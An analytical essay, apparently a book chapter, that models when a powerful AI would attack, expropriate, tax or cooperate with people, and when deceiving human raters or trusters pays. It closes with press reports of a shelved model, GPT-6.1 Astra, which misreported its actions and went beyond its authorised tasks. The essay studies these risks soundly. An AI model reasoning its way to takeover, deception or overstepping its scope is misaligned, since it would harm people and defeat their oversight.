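Some future AI systems may be strong enough to threaten humanity but not strong enough to be confident of winning. Shulman (2010) considers such systems in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself and acquire resources. Shulman replies that such behaviour is less alarming when the AI might lose, because it then has more to gain from cooperation and less from conflict.

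His argument can be put as a comparison. Let *S* be the value of a successful attack to the AI, *F* the value of a failed one and *C* the value of cooperating. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is greater than

(*C* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*)

This is Coleman's rule for a trustor, applied to an AI deciding whether to gamble on violence. If success is worth 100, cooperation 60 and failure 0, the gamble is better than cooperation only when the chance of success is more than 60 per cent.

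Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands people can satisfy with few resources, in case nobody can make AIs that are reliably safe. An AI that wanted a modest amount of computing time might value a successful attack at 100 and cooperation at 95, so it would attack only if it was more than 95 per cent sure of winning. An AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible might value success at 1,000 and cooperation at 60, so it would attack if its chance of winning was above 6 per cent.

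He also recommends credible commitments that make cooperation more attractive compared with a successful attack. This requires *people* to be trustworthy. If the AI saw only an even chance that they would keep a promise worth 60, it would value cooperation at 30, and a 31 per cent chance of winning would be enough to make it attack. A good reputation could therefore protect people from an AI that had no interest in its own reputation.

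The argument weakens as the AI grows stronger. If its chance of winning a conflict is near 100 per cent, it has a selfish reason to keep the peace only if cooperation gives it almost everything it wants.

### Thompson's model of a superintelligent ruler

Thompson's model starts from an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc that people own, which it can buy or steal. The AI buys the zinc if people can punish theft, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity, and if they would lose less by punishing the theft than from the theft itself. Thompson then removes people's ability to punish and asks what else might restrain the AI.

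One possibility is competition. If several equally strong AIs each control a territory, people can move some of their mining to another territory when the local AI takes too much. It may therefore choose to skim, which means taking little enough that they stay. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything once, *T* what it gets in each period by skimming, and *s* what it gets in each later period after people have moved. It skims if

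δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

This is the same condition as in the repeated trust game. With *S* at 25, *T* at 10 and *s* at 4, the AI needs a discount factor of at least 0.71.

For the case where people can't leave, Thompson uses the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has a stake in what its subjects produce. A patient AI taxes people rather than taking everything, because people who have lost everything will mine less next year. The formula is the same, but *s* now falls because people produce less, not because they leave.

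People don't have to think well of the AI to keep working under this arrangement, provided it leaves them enough to make work worthwhile. Trust matters more if the AI wants them to invest. Suppose people produce 20 units when they expect to lose half, and 30 when they believe the tax will never exceed 40 per cent. The AI collects 10 units in the first case and 12 in the second, so it gains 2 from being believed. Thompson suggests that it might accept a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share for this reason. It is still unclear what would stop such a powerful ruler from lifting the cap after people have invested.

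Thompson's last case is an AI with only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. The AI can ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they have not yet mined. If trade is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 8, it will pay in advance when delivery tomorrow is worth at least 80 per cent as much as delivery today. The roles are now reversed, since the AI has to rely on people to deliver. Thompson says that people are worse off in each case than in the one before, but under his own payoffs, people who trade on credit do better than people who pay tax.

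Even when these restraints work, people may be badly off. Thompson accepts that a ruler with a stake in human output might enslave people, but says it would still give them food, healthcare and education if these made them more productive.

### When people have nothing it needs

Every restraint in the model except punishment depends on human output. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) expect that automating all or nearly all jobs will eventually make economic sense, because machines will do them better and copies of a program are cheap. Copying also weakens the argument from comparative advantage, which assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If the AI can run another copy to make zinc, it doesn't have to give up a tenth of a design for each kilogram.

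Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people can earn a living. Suppose a miner's work is worth 5 a day to the AI, but the land and energy that support him would yield 20 if machines used them. The AI could still gain by trading with him if it respected his property, but it would gain more by taking the property.

In Thompson's formula, this means that *s* can be larger than *T*. He assumes that an AI that robs people now gets less in later years, because they produce less. But an AI that can work the mine itself may get more each year once the people are gone. Stealing would then be better for the AI both today and in every later year, so the patience Thompson relies on would not protect people.

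The other restraints, except punishment, fail too. A rival AI that does not need workers has no reason to compete for refugees, although it might let them in if it wanted nothing they owned. Threatening to stop mining has no effect when nobody needs the zinc. Punishment can still work because it depends on people's power, not on their usefulness. A government that could cut off an AI's electricity could restrain it even if every human worker were unemployed.

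An immortal AI may still be impatient. If it could use this year's zinc to double its factories by next year, a unit of zinc now would be worth two next year. Its discount factor would then be 0.5, below the 0.71 it needs in the example. An AI that expects a rival or a newer model to replace it has a similar reason to prefer immediate gains.

Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI. He argues that it would have little reason to steal, and that if its projects harmed people as a side effect, they might pay it to stop. The greater the harm, he says, the greater their incentive to find a way to pay. But people may have nothing to pay with, because this AI by assumption does not need what they produce. It might still want their land or sunlight, which it could take. As Sotala and Yampolskiy point out, an AI could threaten human survival through indifference, without being hostile.

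### Training an AI to want trust

A different proposal is to make trust the AI's final goal, by training it to maximise the total trust that human adults place in it over time. It would then need people however self-sufficient it became, because only they could supply that trust. Supporters also think such an AI might prefer honesty, because trust is slow to build and one exposed lie can destroy it. A fraudster who needs his victim's trust for a week loses little if the truth comes out after a month, but an AI that wanted trust for ever would lose a great deal.

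This works only if people are likely to discover the AI's lies. Suppose that honesty earns the AI 60 units of trust a year indefinitely, while deception earns 90 a year until someone exposes it and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95, honesty is worth 1,200 units. Deception is worth about 620 if the chance of exposure is 10 per cent a year, but more than honesty if the chance is below about 2.6 per cent. Deception, unlike honesty, gets easier as an AI becomes more intelligent.

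The more immediate worry is that training would teach the AI only to seem trustworthy. Suppose it fails at a task. If it admits this, human raters give it 2 points. If it claims success, it gets 10 points when they believe it and loses 5 when they catch it. Training will then reward lying more than confessing unless the raters catch more than about 53 per cent of false claims. The theory of trust capital has the same weakness, since an agent that only seems trustworthy can also gain people's trust.

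Designers could try to count only the trust of sober, well-informed adults whom nobody has bribed or threatened, but they would need a way to measure it that the AI could not manipulate. They would also have to decide how much future trust should count. If it counts for little, the AI can benefit from deceiving people to win their trust quickly. If it counts as much as present trust, the AI might lock up everyone alive today to prevent a war, so that many more people could trust it later. Some would add a rule that the AI must always be honest. That would help, but designers who could reliably instil honesty would have less need of the trust goal.

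### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Today's models still need people's permission, and at least one has lost a release because of its conduct. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI's testers saw more deceptive behaviour in it than in its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

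Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Reliability and obedience are both part of being trustworthy, and in this model reliability improved while obedience got worse.

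OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Paying subscribers and outside developers can use it, and developers pay 20 per cent less than for GPT-6 Astra, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the model follows users' directions more closely when making documents and spreadsheets, but gives no test results on whether it reports its own actions more honestly or stays within its authority. The release therefore shows that OpenAI was satisfied, but not how much the model's conduct had improved.

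GPT-6.1 itself probably lost nothing. An AI loses by being shelved only if it wants people to use it, or wants something it could achieve in use, and the tests did not establish that this one did. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions, look for the cause of the problems and use further training to reward correct behaviour. A merchant turned away by a bank can remember the refusal and behave better, but here the developer changes the model and releases a different version.

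OpenAI bore the clearest loss, going several weeks without the sales it had expected from a finished model. It may have avoided a larger loss, since customers could have discovered the deception themselves. It also had reason to show restraint because, according to Engadget, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight.

OpenAI's incentive to restrain its models depends on how much outsiders learn about them. The company ran the GPT-6.1 tests itself, and it has not always shared bad news quickly. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell them that one of its agents had got into government health statistics systems.

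A developer that releases only the versions that pass its tests can make trustworthy behaviour more common even if no model cares about being released. But a version that deceives the testers well enough will also pass, so this selection favours honest models only to the extent that testers can distinguish them from skilfully deceptive ones.
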